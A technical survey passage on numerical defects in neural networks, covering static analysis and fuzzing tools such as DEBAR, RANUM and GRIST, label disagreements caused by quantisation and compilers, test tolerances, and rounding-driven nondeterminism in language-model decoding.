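Other faults gave ordinary-looking numbers that were wrong. One implementation returned 128 instead of 20 as the remainder of 2,749,682,432 divided by 36. A program can get 128 by first computing the quotient, which is about 76,380,067.6. FP32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the quotient rounds to 76,380,064. Multiplying this by 36 and subtracting the result from the original number leaves 128. A remainder on division by 36 must be less than 36, so 128 is also wrong for every nearby input, which means the algorithm is at fault.

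A single non-finite value can also ruin a training run. Kloberdanz and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a softmax that lacked the usual protection. After a couple of passes through the data, the probability of one wrong class underflowed to 0. The gradient calculation then divided 0 by 0, and the resulting NaN spread to the weights, biases and loss. They note that popular libraries go on training after this happens.

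### Following ranges through the calculation

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced DEBAR, a static analysis tool, which examines a program without running it. DEBAR starts with a range for each input and weight and calculates the range of every later value. It warns when the range entering an operation includes values on which that operation fails, such as 0 for a logarithm.

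Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, built on this method in a tool called RANUM. Their running example is a small classifier with two inputs and two classes. Its loss takes the logarithm of each softmax probability $p$ and also of $1 - p$. If the user specifies that every input, weight and bias lies between −10 and 10, the analysis goes as follows:

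1. Each product of an input and a weight lies between −100 and 100, so the sum of two products lies between −200 and 200.
2. Adding the bias gives logits between −210 and 210.
3. In FP32, softmax turns these into probabilities from 0 to 1, including both ends.
4. Subtracting a probability from 1 also gives a value from 0 to 1.
5. Both logarithms might therefore receive 0, and RANUM flags both.

In exact arithmetic, softmax never returns 0 or 1 for finite logits. Here the logits can differ by as much as 420, which is more than enough for FP32 to round the probabilities to 0 or 1.

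Tracking only the range of each value can cause false alarms because ranges don't show how values depend on each other. Suppose a program draws a rectangle around a centre $c$ between −1 and 1, with an offset $o$ between 1 and 2, and then divides by its area. The edges are at $c - o$ and $c + o$, so the width is $2o$, which lies between 2 and 4. But an analysis that uses only ranges puts the left edge between −3 and 0 and the right edge between 0 and 3. Subtracting these ranges gives a width between 0 and 6, so the analysis warns that the area could be 0. DEBAR avoids this false alarm by also tracking linear relations between values.

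DEBAR gave 529 warnings on 48 research architectures. Zhang and colleagues judged 299 of the warnings (57%) to be correct, and 202 of those came from a single architecture. Their reported accuracy of 93% also counts thousands of safe operations on which DEBAR correctly gave no warning.

What counts as a correct warning depends on the definition of a defect. Write $v_n(x; w)$ for the value that enters operation $n$ when the network has input $x$ and weights $w$, and $I_n$ for the values on which the operation fails. Li and colleagues say that the operation has a numerical defect if

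$$v_n(x; w) \in I_n \quad \text{for some valid input } x \text{ and some valid weights } w$$

This describes the program before training. Every network trained with the program inherits the defect, even if no valid input can trigger it with that network's weights.

### Searching for values that fail

A warning about a numerical failure is more convincing with an input that triggers it. Yan and colleagues used gradients to find such inputs with a tool called GRIST. Odena and Goodfellow had doubted that gradients could guide a search for NaNs, and a year before GRIST, Zhang and colleagues thought gradient-based attacks would be hard to adapt to the task.

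To make a logarithm fail, GRIST takes the value $v$ that enters it, asks the library for the gradient of $v$ with respect to the program's input and repeatedly takes a step that lowers $v$ towards 0:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\left(x_t - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x v(x_t))\right)$$

The clip function keeps each value within its legal range, and $\epsilon$ is 0.15 by default. This is the fast gradient sign method applied repeatedly, with $v$ in place of the classifier's loss. Using only the gradient's sign helps because the steps stay the same size even as a softmax probability and its gradient approach 0.

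Unlike an adversarial attack, GRIST doesn't limit the total change to an input. A mutated photograph must still have legal pixel values, but it need not look like the original. GRIST can also change random values in the program, such as the initial weights.

One of its finds was a safeguard that didn't work. Programmers often add a small constant so that a logarithm never receives 0, and this program computed

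$$\log(10^{-10} + 1 - p)$$

FP32 rounds $10^{-10} + 1$ to 1, so the $10^{-10}$ is lost before the program subtracts $p$. If $p$ has rounded to 1, the program still takes the logarithm of 0. Computing $(1 - p) + 10^{-10}$ would have kept the constant.

RANUM changed the starting point of the search. Adversarial attacks often do better from random starting points, so Li and colleagues first try 100 random combinations of inputs and weights. If none fails, they follow gradients from the best one. For the small classifier, RANUM found the input (10, −10), biases of 0.9 and −0.9, and these weights:

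$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ -5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logits are then 100.9 and −100.9. Softmax returns 1 and 0 in FP32, and both logarithms fail.

Training might never produce such weights, so RANUM also searches for a training example that leads to them. In this case, it starts with weights of ±0.1 and biases of 0, and finds the input (5.635, −5.635) with the first class as the correct label. The untrained network gives that class a probability of 9.5%. With a learning rate of 1, one training step therefore changes each bias by about 0.905 and each weight by about 0.905 × 5.635 = 5.1, which produces the failing values.

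On the benchmark described below, RANUM found a suitable training example in 93% of runs, compared with 82% for random search. The successful runs show that training can reach the failure, but each used one large step on one specially built example, which is very different from ordinary training on real data.

### Results on the shared benchmark

Yan and colleagues assembled 63 programs containing 79 known numerical defects, and later tools have used the same collection. Both search tools ran ten times with a limit of 30 minutes, as did the programs on their own data:

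| Method | Defects found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running each program on its own data | 45 | 1,091 seconds |
| DEBAR (static analysis) | 48 | About 2 seconds per program |
| GRIST (gradient search) | 78 | 115 seconds |
| RANUM (gradient search from random starts) | 79 | 7 seconds |

(The times for GRIST and RANUM come from the same machine, and the other two from a different one. A defect counts as found if at least one run triggered it.)

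DEBAR also raised 12 false alarms and missed 31 defects, although in principle its ranges contain every possible value and it should miss nothing. Of the missed defects, 23 were in programs that build their sequence of operations as they run, as PyTorch programs usually do. DEBAR can't analyse these programs. RANUM's static analysis can, and it flagged all 79 defects.

The benchmark favours these tools, since 56 of its 79 defects were previously unknown and were included because GRIST or DEBAR had found them. It therefore provides little evidence about defects that both tools miss.

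Many of the defects are also easy to trigger when the search can choose the weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, random sampling without gradients triggered a defect in 760 of 790 runs. Random search found no NaN in a million samples on TensorFuzz's network, where the weights were already trained and only the image could change. The two results concern different programs, so the freedom to choose weights may not explain the whole difference.

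### Fixes that clip values

RANUM also suggests fixes. The user chooses where to restrict the calculation, and RANUM looks for wide limits that keep every operation within its valid range. It found fixes for all 79 defects when it could restrict both weights and inputs, for 72 when it could restrict only weights, and for 37 when it could restrict only inputs.

Li and colleagues compared RANUM's fixes with what developers had done in 53 cases. They decided that 13 needed no fix, including defects planted to test tools and defects in programs that only use fixed weights. In the other 40, they rated RANUM's fix as better in 30, equivalent in 7 and worse in 3. The 30 include cases in which developers had proposed no fix, or only a rule of thumb such as a lower learning rate, so the 37 cases rated equivalent or better were not all comparisons with carefully designed repairs.

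One suggested fix for the small classifier doesn't work in FP32. It restricts the inputs to between −1 and 1 but leaves the weights and biases between −10 and 10, so the two logits can still differ by 60. Once they differ by more than about 17, the larger probability rounds to 1, so $1 - p$ is 0 and its logarithm fails as before.

Another suggestion is to replace any value below $10^{-38}$ just before each logarithm. This prevents the infinity, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the logits are 20 and 0 and the second class is correct. Both logarithms in the loss should be about −20, which gives a loss of 20. But the first probability rounds to 1, so the program replaces $1 - p = 0$ with $10^{-38}$ and gets a logarithm of −87.5. The loss is then about 54. An oracle that checks only for infinity and NaN would accept the repaired program, although this loss is about 2.7 times the correct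 value.

Clipping also blocks the gradient whenever it changes a value, which can hinder training. In two cases, Li and colleagues therefore preferred the developers' fix, which added $10^{-6}$ to the logarithm's input instead.

### Soft assertions and silent errors

GRIST and RANUM rely on people to write down the values on which each operation fails. That is easy for a logarithm but hard for a function such as matrix inversion. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, train a small model to learn the failing values. Their tool, Soft Assertion Fuzzer, works like this:

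1. Test an unstable function by itself on many inputs, and use an oracle to label each result as correct or wrong.
2. Train a model to say whether values should increase, decrease or stay as they are in order to cause a failure. If 10 fails and 30 works, for example, the model learns "decrease" for 30 and "no change" for 10.
3. Run a program that uses the function and give the model the values that reach it.
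4. Use gradients to turn the model's advice into a change to the program's input, and repeat.
5. When the model says "no change", run the function and let the oracle decide whether it has failed.

The model, called a soft assertion, is often wrong, with average F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.67 (1 is perfect). Because the oracle makes the final decision, these errors waste time but don't cause false alarms.

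Sharmin and colleagues listed 61 unstable functions, 56 of them from DeepStability, and trained models for 25 of the 61. Their fuzzer found all 79 benchmark defects in an average of 0.65 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for RANUM and 44 seconds for GRIST on the same machine. It also found 13 new defects in 15 programs from GitHub, while each of five other tools found three. Developers had confirmed one of the 13 when the paper came out.

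Nine of the new defects produced infinity or NaN, which the other tools could in principle detect too. To find the rest, the fuzzer needed oracles that check finite outputs. These oracles compare the result with a known range, a more stable formula, a second library, or a higher-precision calculation.

The higher-precision oracle can flag a program as wrong because of rounding that happened before the program started. In an example from Sharmin and colleagues, a 32-bit calculation of the remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53 returned 35 instead of 19. FP32 can't store 1,933,053,808, and the nearest number it can store is 16 higher, which has a remainder of exactly 35. The backward error is tiny, but the remainder function turns this small change in the input into a large change in the answer. In the earlier case, by contrast, 128 could not be right for any input.

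### A wrong similarity and a missed tumour

The cosine similarity of two vectors doesn't depend on their lengths:

$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

When computing cosine similarity, PyTorch 2.2.1 replaced any vector length below $10^{-8}$ with $10^{-8}$ to avoid division by zero. In the case that Sharmin and colleagues describe, the vector $y$ has length $9.23 \times 10^{-9}$ and the true similarity is 0.910. PyTorch divided by $10^{-8}$ instead of the true length, so it returned 0.910 × 0.923 = 0.840. The program used 1 minus the similarity as a distance, which rose from 0.090 to 0.160.

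This error comes almost entirely from PyTorch replacing the length, not from rounding, so repeating the calculation with more bits would give 0.840 again. The fuzzer found the error by comparing PyTorch with NumPy, another numerical library. A metamorphic test could also find it, since multiplying $y$ by 1,000 should leave the similarity unchanged but here raises it to 0.910.

The error could change the order in which a program ranks stored items by their similarity to a query. An item with a true similarity of 0.910 would rank below one with 0.880 if its vector were short enough. However, the vector's length would have to be about 10⁻⁸, and many programs scale their vectors to length 1 beforehand.

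The tumour case looks more serious. TumorScope is a small network that scores brain scans from 0 to 1, where above 0.5 means "tumor". It gave several scans with a visible tumour scores from 0.4984 to 0.4991, and so classified them as "no tumor". Sharmin and colleagues attribute this to poorly chosen random starting weights. They say the first layer then produced mostly small or negative values, ReLU turned the negative ones into zeros, and the later layers received little information about the image. With a different method of choosing the starting weights, the network scored the same scans between 0.75 and 0.97.

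These seem to be ordinary scans from the dataset, not images the fuzzer altered, so the failure is realistic in that sense. But the network looks like it failed to learn. A score of 0.499 is almost exactly halfway between the two answers, and a network that receives mostly zeros will return nearly the same score for every image. Three general-purpose Python fuzzers also found the failure, two of them in under a second, which suggests that triggering it took no special input.

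Changing the starting weights and retraining also produces a different network, so the better scores don't show that the first network's arithmetic was inaccurate. Testing that would require keeping its trained weights and repeating the calculation at higher precision. If the explanation about zeros is right, the score would stay close to 0.499.

### Library functions in 2026

Basic numerical functions still contain defects of this kind. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,718 functions from twelve libraries, including current versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its tool, VistaFuzz, has a language model read each function's documentation and list the inputs the function should accept. The tool then tries ordinary, extreme and borderline values for 60 seconds.

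VistaFuzz reports a failure when a function crashes or when a non-finite result contradicts the documentation. It also checks the reverse, such as a NaN that should have passed through a function but disappeared. The oracles flagged 121 cases, and Duan and colleagues discarded 47 after checking them by hand. Of the 74 they reported, 63 came from the NaN oracle, and developers have confirmed 38 of those as bugs.

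Seventeen reports concern the same kind of mistake in two related functions. One of them, $I_0$, is a Bessel function that grows slightly more slowly than $e^x$. For large $x$ it is approximately

$$I_0(x) \approx \frac{e^x}{\sqrt{2\pi x}}$$

At $x = 713$ the true value is about $6.7 \times 10^{307}$, which fits in double precision. But $e^{713}$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{309}$ and overflows, so a program that computes the exponential first returns infinity. VistaFuzz found this fault in SciPy and then in six other libraries. It also found that TensorFlow's error function, which should return 1 for very large inputs, returned NaN at $10^{200}$.

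These tests involve no trained network, so the faults are in the library code. Few networks would pass $10^{200}$ to a function, and FP32 can't represent it. The defects matter more to scientific programs that work in double precision.

*GPU-Fuzz (2026)* searches for memory errors in code that runs on graphics processors. These errors can also corrupt values without crashing the program.

### What a numerical defect says about a trained network

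Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed and only the input can still trigger a defect. The function the network has learned partly determines whether any valid input does so, because it determines how large the values become. How easily a small change to the input alters the label has no direct effect on this.

For the unsafe log-softmax, the simplest way to produce a NaN is to raise the largest logit until its gap to another logit passes the FP32 threshold of about 104, whereas an adversarial attack has to reduce the margin to zero.

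If a network's logits always lie between −50 and 50, they can't differ by more than 100, so this defect never appears in FP32, although the network may still have an adversarial example close to every photograph. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change any image's label in exact arithmetic, so the adversarial examples stay the same, but the defect may now occur. Replacing the unsafe formula with log-sum-exp removes the defect, also without changing any label.

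## When two versions of the same network disagree

A numerical defect makes a program return a badly wrong value. But two versions of the same network can also give different answers to the same input when neither has a defect. If the two programs compute logits $\hat F_1(x)$ and $\hat F_2(x)$, they disagree on $x$ when

$$\arg\max_k \hat F_{1,k}(x) \ne \arg\max_k \hat F_{2,k}(x)$$

where arg max picks the class with the largest logit. Nobody has altered the input, so this is not an adversarial example, and both programs may be as accurate as their number formats allow.

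Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) illustrate this with a clothing classifier in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. For one image, the classifier outputs "shirt" with a confidence of about 0.987 on two Intel processors and an AMD processor, and the confidences differ only in the eighth decimal place. For a second image, found by searching for borderline cases, it outputs "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "coat" with confidence 0.49999996 on the AMD processor.

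The size of such differences depends on what changed between the versions. Reordering a sum leaves the learned function alone and changes only the rounding. Storing the weights with fewer bits replaces the function with a slightly different one, which usually matters more. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured this by converting four image classifiers with four widely used tools and comparing their labels with the original network's on 7,854 photographs:

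| Converted version | Photographs whose label changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 throughout (27 conversions) | None |
| FP32, but with matrix inputs cut to 11 significant bits | 0.01–0.11% |
| FP16 | 0.13–0.33% |
| 8-bit integers, accuracy within one point of the original | 2.4–4.1% |
| 8-bit integers, all other conversions | 8–98% |

### Fewer bits

The 8-bit format, INT8, stores each number $x$ as a whole number $q$ from about −127 to 127, with a scale $s$ shared by many numbers, so that $x \approx sq$. With $s = 0.05$, for example, 1.23 is stored as 25, which represents 1.25, and anything above 6.35 is stored as 127, which represents 6.35. The conversion tool usually chooses the scales for the activations by running the network on a few hundred sample images.

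Accuracy can hide the resulting changes because some correct mistakes while others introduce them. One INT8 version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changed 4.07% of the labels, or about 320. It corrected 102 of the original network's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The remaining 104 or so changes replaced one wrong label with another. When Rane rebuilt the same version using a different set of 256 sample images, the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs, almost as often as either disagreed with the original.

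Integer arithmetic removes one source of disagreement, the order of addition, because whole numbers add exactly in any order unless the total overflows. Chen (2026) calculates in *The Integer Alibi* that a 32-bit total can safely hold more than 130,000 products of the size that occurred in the tested networks. Without overflow, any difference between two programs must arise when they multiply the total by the scales and round the result. Chen compared two GPU programs on 448 layers from language models and found differences of at most one BF16 step. When the weight scales were powers of two, which only shift the exponent, the outputs matched bit for bit.

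This remedy failed to make an Intel processor and a Raspberry Pi agree. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same INT8 file of ResNet-50, with fixed scales, on several devices. Two devices using the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. In FP32, every pair agreed on all 1,000. Forcing the scales to powers of two lowered agreement between the Intel processor and the Raspberry Pi from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the scales, because the coarser scales enlarged the differences between the two routines.

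*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that two ARM processors produced identical bytes for 500 images on each of two networks, even though they used different integer instructions. This is a counterexample to Shin's conclusion that devices agree on every input only if they run the same integer routine. The processors' software presumably scaled and rounded the exact totals in the same way. The INT8 networks still disagreed with their FP32 originals on 34 and 40 of the 500 images, so the disagreement here came entirely from using fewer bits, not from changing the processor.

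### Fused operations and convolution algorithms

Compilers speed up a network by fusing operations, so that the chip doesn't have to round and store every intermediate result. In BF16, the square of 1.0078125 rounds to 1.015625, and subtracting 1.015625 leaves 0. A fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end, and returns the correct result, about 0.000061. The fused program is more accurate here, but a tester who treats the unfused program as the reference would count the difference as an error in the fused one.

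Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, tested how often two such compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT, change a network's label near a given input. They made small random changes to the input, ran the original and compiled networks on each changed version, and checked whether the labels differed more than once in 1,000 samples. Of 840 combinations of input and compiler, 817 passed, 4 failed and 19 were inconclusive. The researchers caution that a failure doesn't prove the compiler has a bug. A pass doesn't rule out disagreements that random sampling would rarely find.

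Convolution layers add another choice, because a program can compute the same convolution by several algorithms. Sliding a filter $(g_0, g_1, g_2)$ along four inputs $(d_0, d_1, d_2, d_3)$ gives two outputs and takes six multiplications if done directly. Winograd's method needs four:

$$m_1 = (d_0 - d_2)\,g_0, \qquad m_2 = (d_1 + d_2)\,\tfrac{g_0 + g_1 + g_2}{2}, \qquad m_3 = (d_2 - d_1)\,\tfrac{g_0 - g_1 + g_2}{2}, \qquad m_4 = (d_1 - d_3)\,g_2$$

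The outputs are $m_1 + m_2 + m_3$ and $m_2 - m_3 - m_4$. In exact arithmetic they equal the direct results, but the method adds and subtracts terms that later cancel. With inputs (1, 0, 512, 0) and filter (1, 0, 0), the first output should be 1. In BF16, $1 - 512$ rounds to −512, so Winograd's method returns $-512 + 256 + 256 = 0$. Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018) prove in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* that the method's error bound grows exponentially with the size of the convolution, though they found ways to reduce the error.

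On GPUs, Schlögl and colleagues traced most differences to this choice of algorithm. Before processing the first image, the TensorFlow library times each available algorithm once on random data and picks the fastest for each layer. Two GPUs produced identical results until the last three convolutions, where one switched to Winograd's method and the other didn't. Even on a single GPU, TensorFlow can choose differently from one session to the next, because memory delays and other conditions affect the timing. In 33 sessions with the same network and image, one GPU used six sequences of algorithms and returned four different outputs.

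On ordinary processors, outputs differed mainly because of the number of cores and the width of the vector instructions, which add several numbers at once. Both determine how the program groups a sum. Using more cores can reduce the differences. Among nine processor designs, the number of distinct outputs fell from five with two cores to three with 16, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions. Across all 75 platforms in the study, running the same image through the same network could produce up to 26 different outputs, but the labels of natural images rarely changed.

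### Sums whose order varies

Schlögl and colleagues ruled out varying summation order as a cause in their own tests. Other programs do let each group of GPU threads add its result as soon as it finishes. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied whether this alone can change a label. They started with a linear classifier that has $d = 1{,}000$ inputs and answers "positive" when $\hat n \cdot x \ge 0$, where

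$$\hat n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d(d-1)}}\,(d-1,\ -1,\ \ldots,\ -1)$$

They chose points exactly on the boundary, where the true sum is 0, and computed the sum in different orders. The results ranged over about $\pm 3 \times 10^{-9}$, so some orders gave one class and some the other. When they ran the same sum 1,000 times on an H100 GPU and let the hardware determine the order, the range was about $\pm 0.9 \times 10^{-9}$. The hardware evidently did not produce all the orders they had tried by hand.

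A wrong answer could be as rare as one in 1,000 identical runs. At that rate, a tester who repeats the run 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

The effect disappears further from the boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues increased the distance in steps of $10^{-12}$. After 2,400 steps, none of the orders they tried changed the answer, and in the real runs the changes stopped after 700. They had picked $\hat n$ so that they would need to try only 1,000 orders. But the 999 smaller terms in the sum generally differ from one another too, so these were only some of the possible orders. A guarantee for every order needs an error bound instead. If $u$ is the unit roundoff and $du$ is small, no order can change the sign when

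$$|\hat n \cdot x| > \frac{du}{1 - du} \sum_i |\hat n_i x_i|$$

For inputs with standard deviation 1, the right-hand side is about $10^{-13}$ in double precision, the reported format. A spread of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ therefore implies much larger inputs or lower precision somewhere in the calculation. These distances can't be used to estimate the distances for other classifiers.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues' second experiment used graph neural networks, which classify each item in a set of linked items by combining information from its neighbours. The neighbours have no natural order, and the standard software adds their contributions in whatever order the GPU finishes computing them. The researchers trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on CORA, a set of research papers linked by citations, and tested each copy on 500 papers. They ran every test 10,000 times in FP32 and counted a paper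 as misclassified if any run gave the wrong class.

This strict rule did not change the average, which was 405 correct answers with or without a fixed order. The two averages also matched for every kind of altered input. Ordinary variation between runs therefore had little effect on the overall score.

Unfavourable orders of addition did more harm, and other work running on the same chip can bias the order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard robustness figures, which ignore such effects, may be overstated by up to 4.6%. They attribute that figure to inputs that an attack had moved towards the boundary, where the average number of correct answers fell from 316 to 303. That drop is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the original number, which doesn't quite match the 4.6%. A search for the worst order lowered the average further, to 298, but it assumed that the GPU could add the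 numbers in any order. On unaltered inputs, the same search lowered the average only from 405 to 402.

### Searching near the decision boundary

Since disagreements need small margins, a search can look for small margins directly. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, did this with a genetic algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 noisy copies of a seed image, with a limit on the change to any pixel.
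2. Run the network on each copy and score it by the gap between its two largest logits. A smaller gap is better.
3. Stop if the two versions of the network disagree on any copy.
4. Otherwise keep the best copy, replace the others by mixing the pixels of good copies and changing some at random, and return to step 2.

Unlike TensorFuzz's coverage rule, this score always favours images nearer a boundary. The table gives the share of 100 seed images for which each tool found a disagreement with the original network, within two minutes per seed for the 16-bit versions and three minutes for the others:

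| Network | All weights 16-bit: TensorFuzz | All weights 16-bit: DiffChaser | 1% of weights 16-bit: DiffChaser | TensorFlow Lite, not quantised: DiffChaser | Core ML, not quantised: DiffChaser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 0% | 100% | 92% | 15% | 89% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 2% | 100% | 95% | 18% | 85% |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | 40% | 100% | 82% | 4% | 100% |

(TensorFlow Lite and Core ML convert networks for phones. The time limit and the choice of networks may explain why TensorFuzz did so much worse here than in Odena and Goodfellow's own 16-bit experiment, where it succeeded for 70% of seeds.)

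DiffChaser succeeded for most seeds even when only one weight in a hundred had lost precision. Its success rate is therefore a better measure of how well it finds boundaries than of how much harm the conversion did. The results for unquantised networks surprised Xie and colleagues, who suggest that differences in implementation or precision between the platforms caused them. These results don't contradict Rane's finding that FP32 conversions changed no labels, because Rane tested natural photographs, and few of those lie close enough to a boundary for such small differences to change the label.

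*DiverGet* (2022) replaced DiffChaser's white noise with distortions that can occur in real images, so the disagreements it finds are more relevant to ordinary use. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes specially made images that a network labels as a cat when it runs on one maths library and as a dog when it runs on another.

A tester can also find low-margin images without mutating anything. Before making any conversion, Rane took 2,000 training images and kept the 200 with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. One INT8 version of ResNet-50 changed the labels of 51 of these, compared with 10 of 200 random images. All 40 image-classifier conversions that altered at least 0.5% of the labels in the main test also changed the label of at least one low-margin image. The exact FP32 conversions changed none. This check is sensitive and takes little compute, but it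 flags conversions that kept their accuracy as well as those that lost it.

### How much difference to allow

Most tests of numerical code compare numbers instead of labels, so somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The usual rule accepts an output $o$ if it is close enough to a reference value $r$:

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |r|$$

By default, the PyTorch library sets the absolute tolerance atol to 0.00001. The relative tolerance rtol is 0.016 for BF16, 0.001 for FP16 and 0.0000013 for FP32. A correct program can easily fail a test that uses these tolerances. In BF16, 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 instead of 1, and the allowed error is only about 0.016.

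Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct GPU programs from Liger, a library for training language models. The reference result was often less accurate than the program's. In one case the true value was 0.00146491 and the program returned 0.00146484, but PyTorch's own BF16 calculation gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high.

Developers often respond to false alarms by loosening the tolerance. Shi estimates from the histories of 11 libraries that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One Liger test allows an absolute error of 10,000. A test in vLLM, a program for running language models, set both tolerances to 0.5 for most settings and checked only part of the output. It missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted the results. The fix included lowering the tolerance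 to between 0.005 and 0.01.

No single tolerance suits every input, because rounding errors grow with the terms of a sum while the sum itself may be close to zero. For one BF16 program, Shi found that correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on inputs chosen to be difficult. With the larger tolerance, a bug that causes 5% errors on ordinary inputs would pass.

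Shi's alternative uses the input, the number formats and the points where the program rounds to calculate a separate limit for each output. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct programs on each of two GPUs, and it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. The tighter limits assume that rounding errors average out to zero. If they don't, which can happen when all the inputs are identical, for example, the error may grow faster. A worst-case mode avoids this assumption.

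Fixed limits can still help find large errors. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports a possible bug when any output changes by more than 0.001. In *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), checking only for crashes found 31 faulty cases, and comparing numerical outputs raised the total to 354. Further checks raised it to 539, with four false alarms. These counts don't include faults too small to exceed the limits.

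Checking logits against a tolerance doesn't show whether the labels agree, either. If the top two logits differ by 0.0002, a change of 0.0005 in one of them can reverse their order while staying within a tolerance of 0.001. Changes of 0.5 exceed that tolerance but can't change the label if the top logit leads by 5.

### A small margin or a coding error

To explain a disagreement, a tester can start with the half-margin rule. When two FP32 versions disagree on a near tie, rounding is enough to explain the difference. If the margin is 4, some logit must differ by at least 2 between the versions, and the tester should look for a mistake in the code or the conversion.

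A disagreement on an image with a small margin can come from a bug or from rounding. A bug that shifts every logit by up to 0.05, for example, would change only the labels of near ties. The tester therefore has to check whether the two versions' logits differ by more than the expected rounding error, on confident images as well as borderline ones. Repeating both calculations at higher precision helps show which version has the larger error.

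Quantised networks need an additional comparison, because their logits should differ from the original network's even when the code is correct. The tester can evaluate the network in high precision using the quantised weights and scales. Comparing this result with the original network's output shows how much the output changes from using fewer bits, and any difference between this result and the device's output comes from rounding or a coding error.

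Which labels change can help identify the cause of a disagreement. In Rane's INT8 versions of ResNet-50, an image whose label changed had a smaller margin than one whose label stayed the same in 90–97% of random pairs. For EfficientNet, where every INT8 version lost at least nine points of accuracy, the figure was only 63–84%, because many confident answers changed too. Changes to confident answers don't establish a coding error, since badly chosen scales can also cause them.

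Both causes are common. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in software for running language models and attributes about 19% to rounding alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. *Scalpel* (2025) traces NaNs and inconsistent outputs in driving software to mismatched implementations, loss of precision and randomness.

One failure Shin reported shows how such comparisons can locate a fault. An INT8 version of ResNet-50 compiled and ran on a Qualcomm chip without an error message, but its accuracy was 0.5% instead of about 75%. The same file scored 75.3% on an ordinary processor, so the quantised network was sound. The unquantised network scored 74.5% on the Qualcomm chip, so the chip could run the network. That left the way the chip's software handled the INT8 scales, and Shin found that the software had ignored the scales in the file. When Qualcomm's own tool chose the scales, accuracy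 rose to 73.5%.

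## Rounding errors in large language models

An image classifier makes one decision per image, but a language model makes one for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A user can set the model to always choose the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding or setting the temperature to zero. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would then always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because two tokens sometimes have almost equal logits and a small rounding difference determines which one the model chooses.

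*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two BF16 runs on the same question that produced identical text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on. The gap between the two words' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step would account for the change if the logits were in that range.

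### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems), a larger maths set called MATH500 and three sets of programming tasks. Each model ran in 12 configurations: on A100 or L40S GPUs, on two GPUs or four, and with 8, 16 or 32 prompts at a time. The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points:

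| Model | BF16, AIME | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

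The abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. The figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores, so the best and worst scores must differ by at least six of the 30 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, independently in every run, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. So on this test, one greedy run in BF16 was about as unpredictable as if the model had sampled its words at random, though 12 scores give only a rough estimate.

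Answer lengths also varied. On AIME in BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with 119 and 211 for the two chat models. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero.

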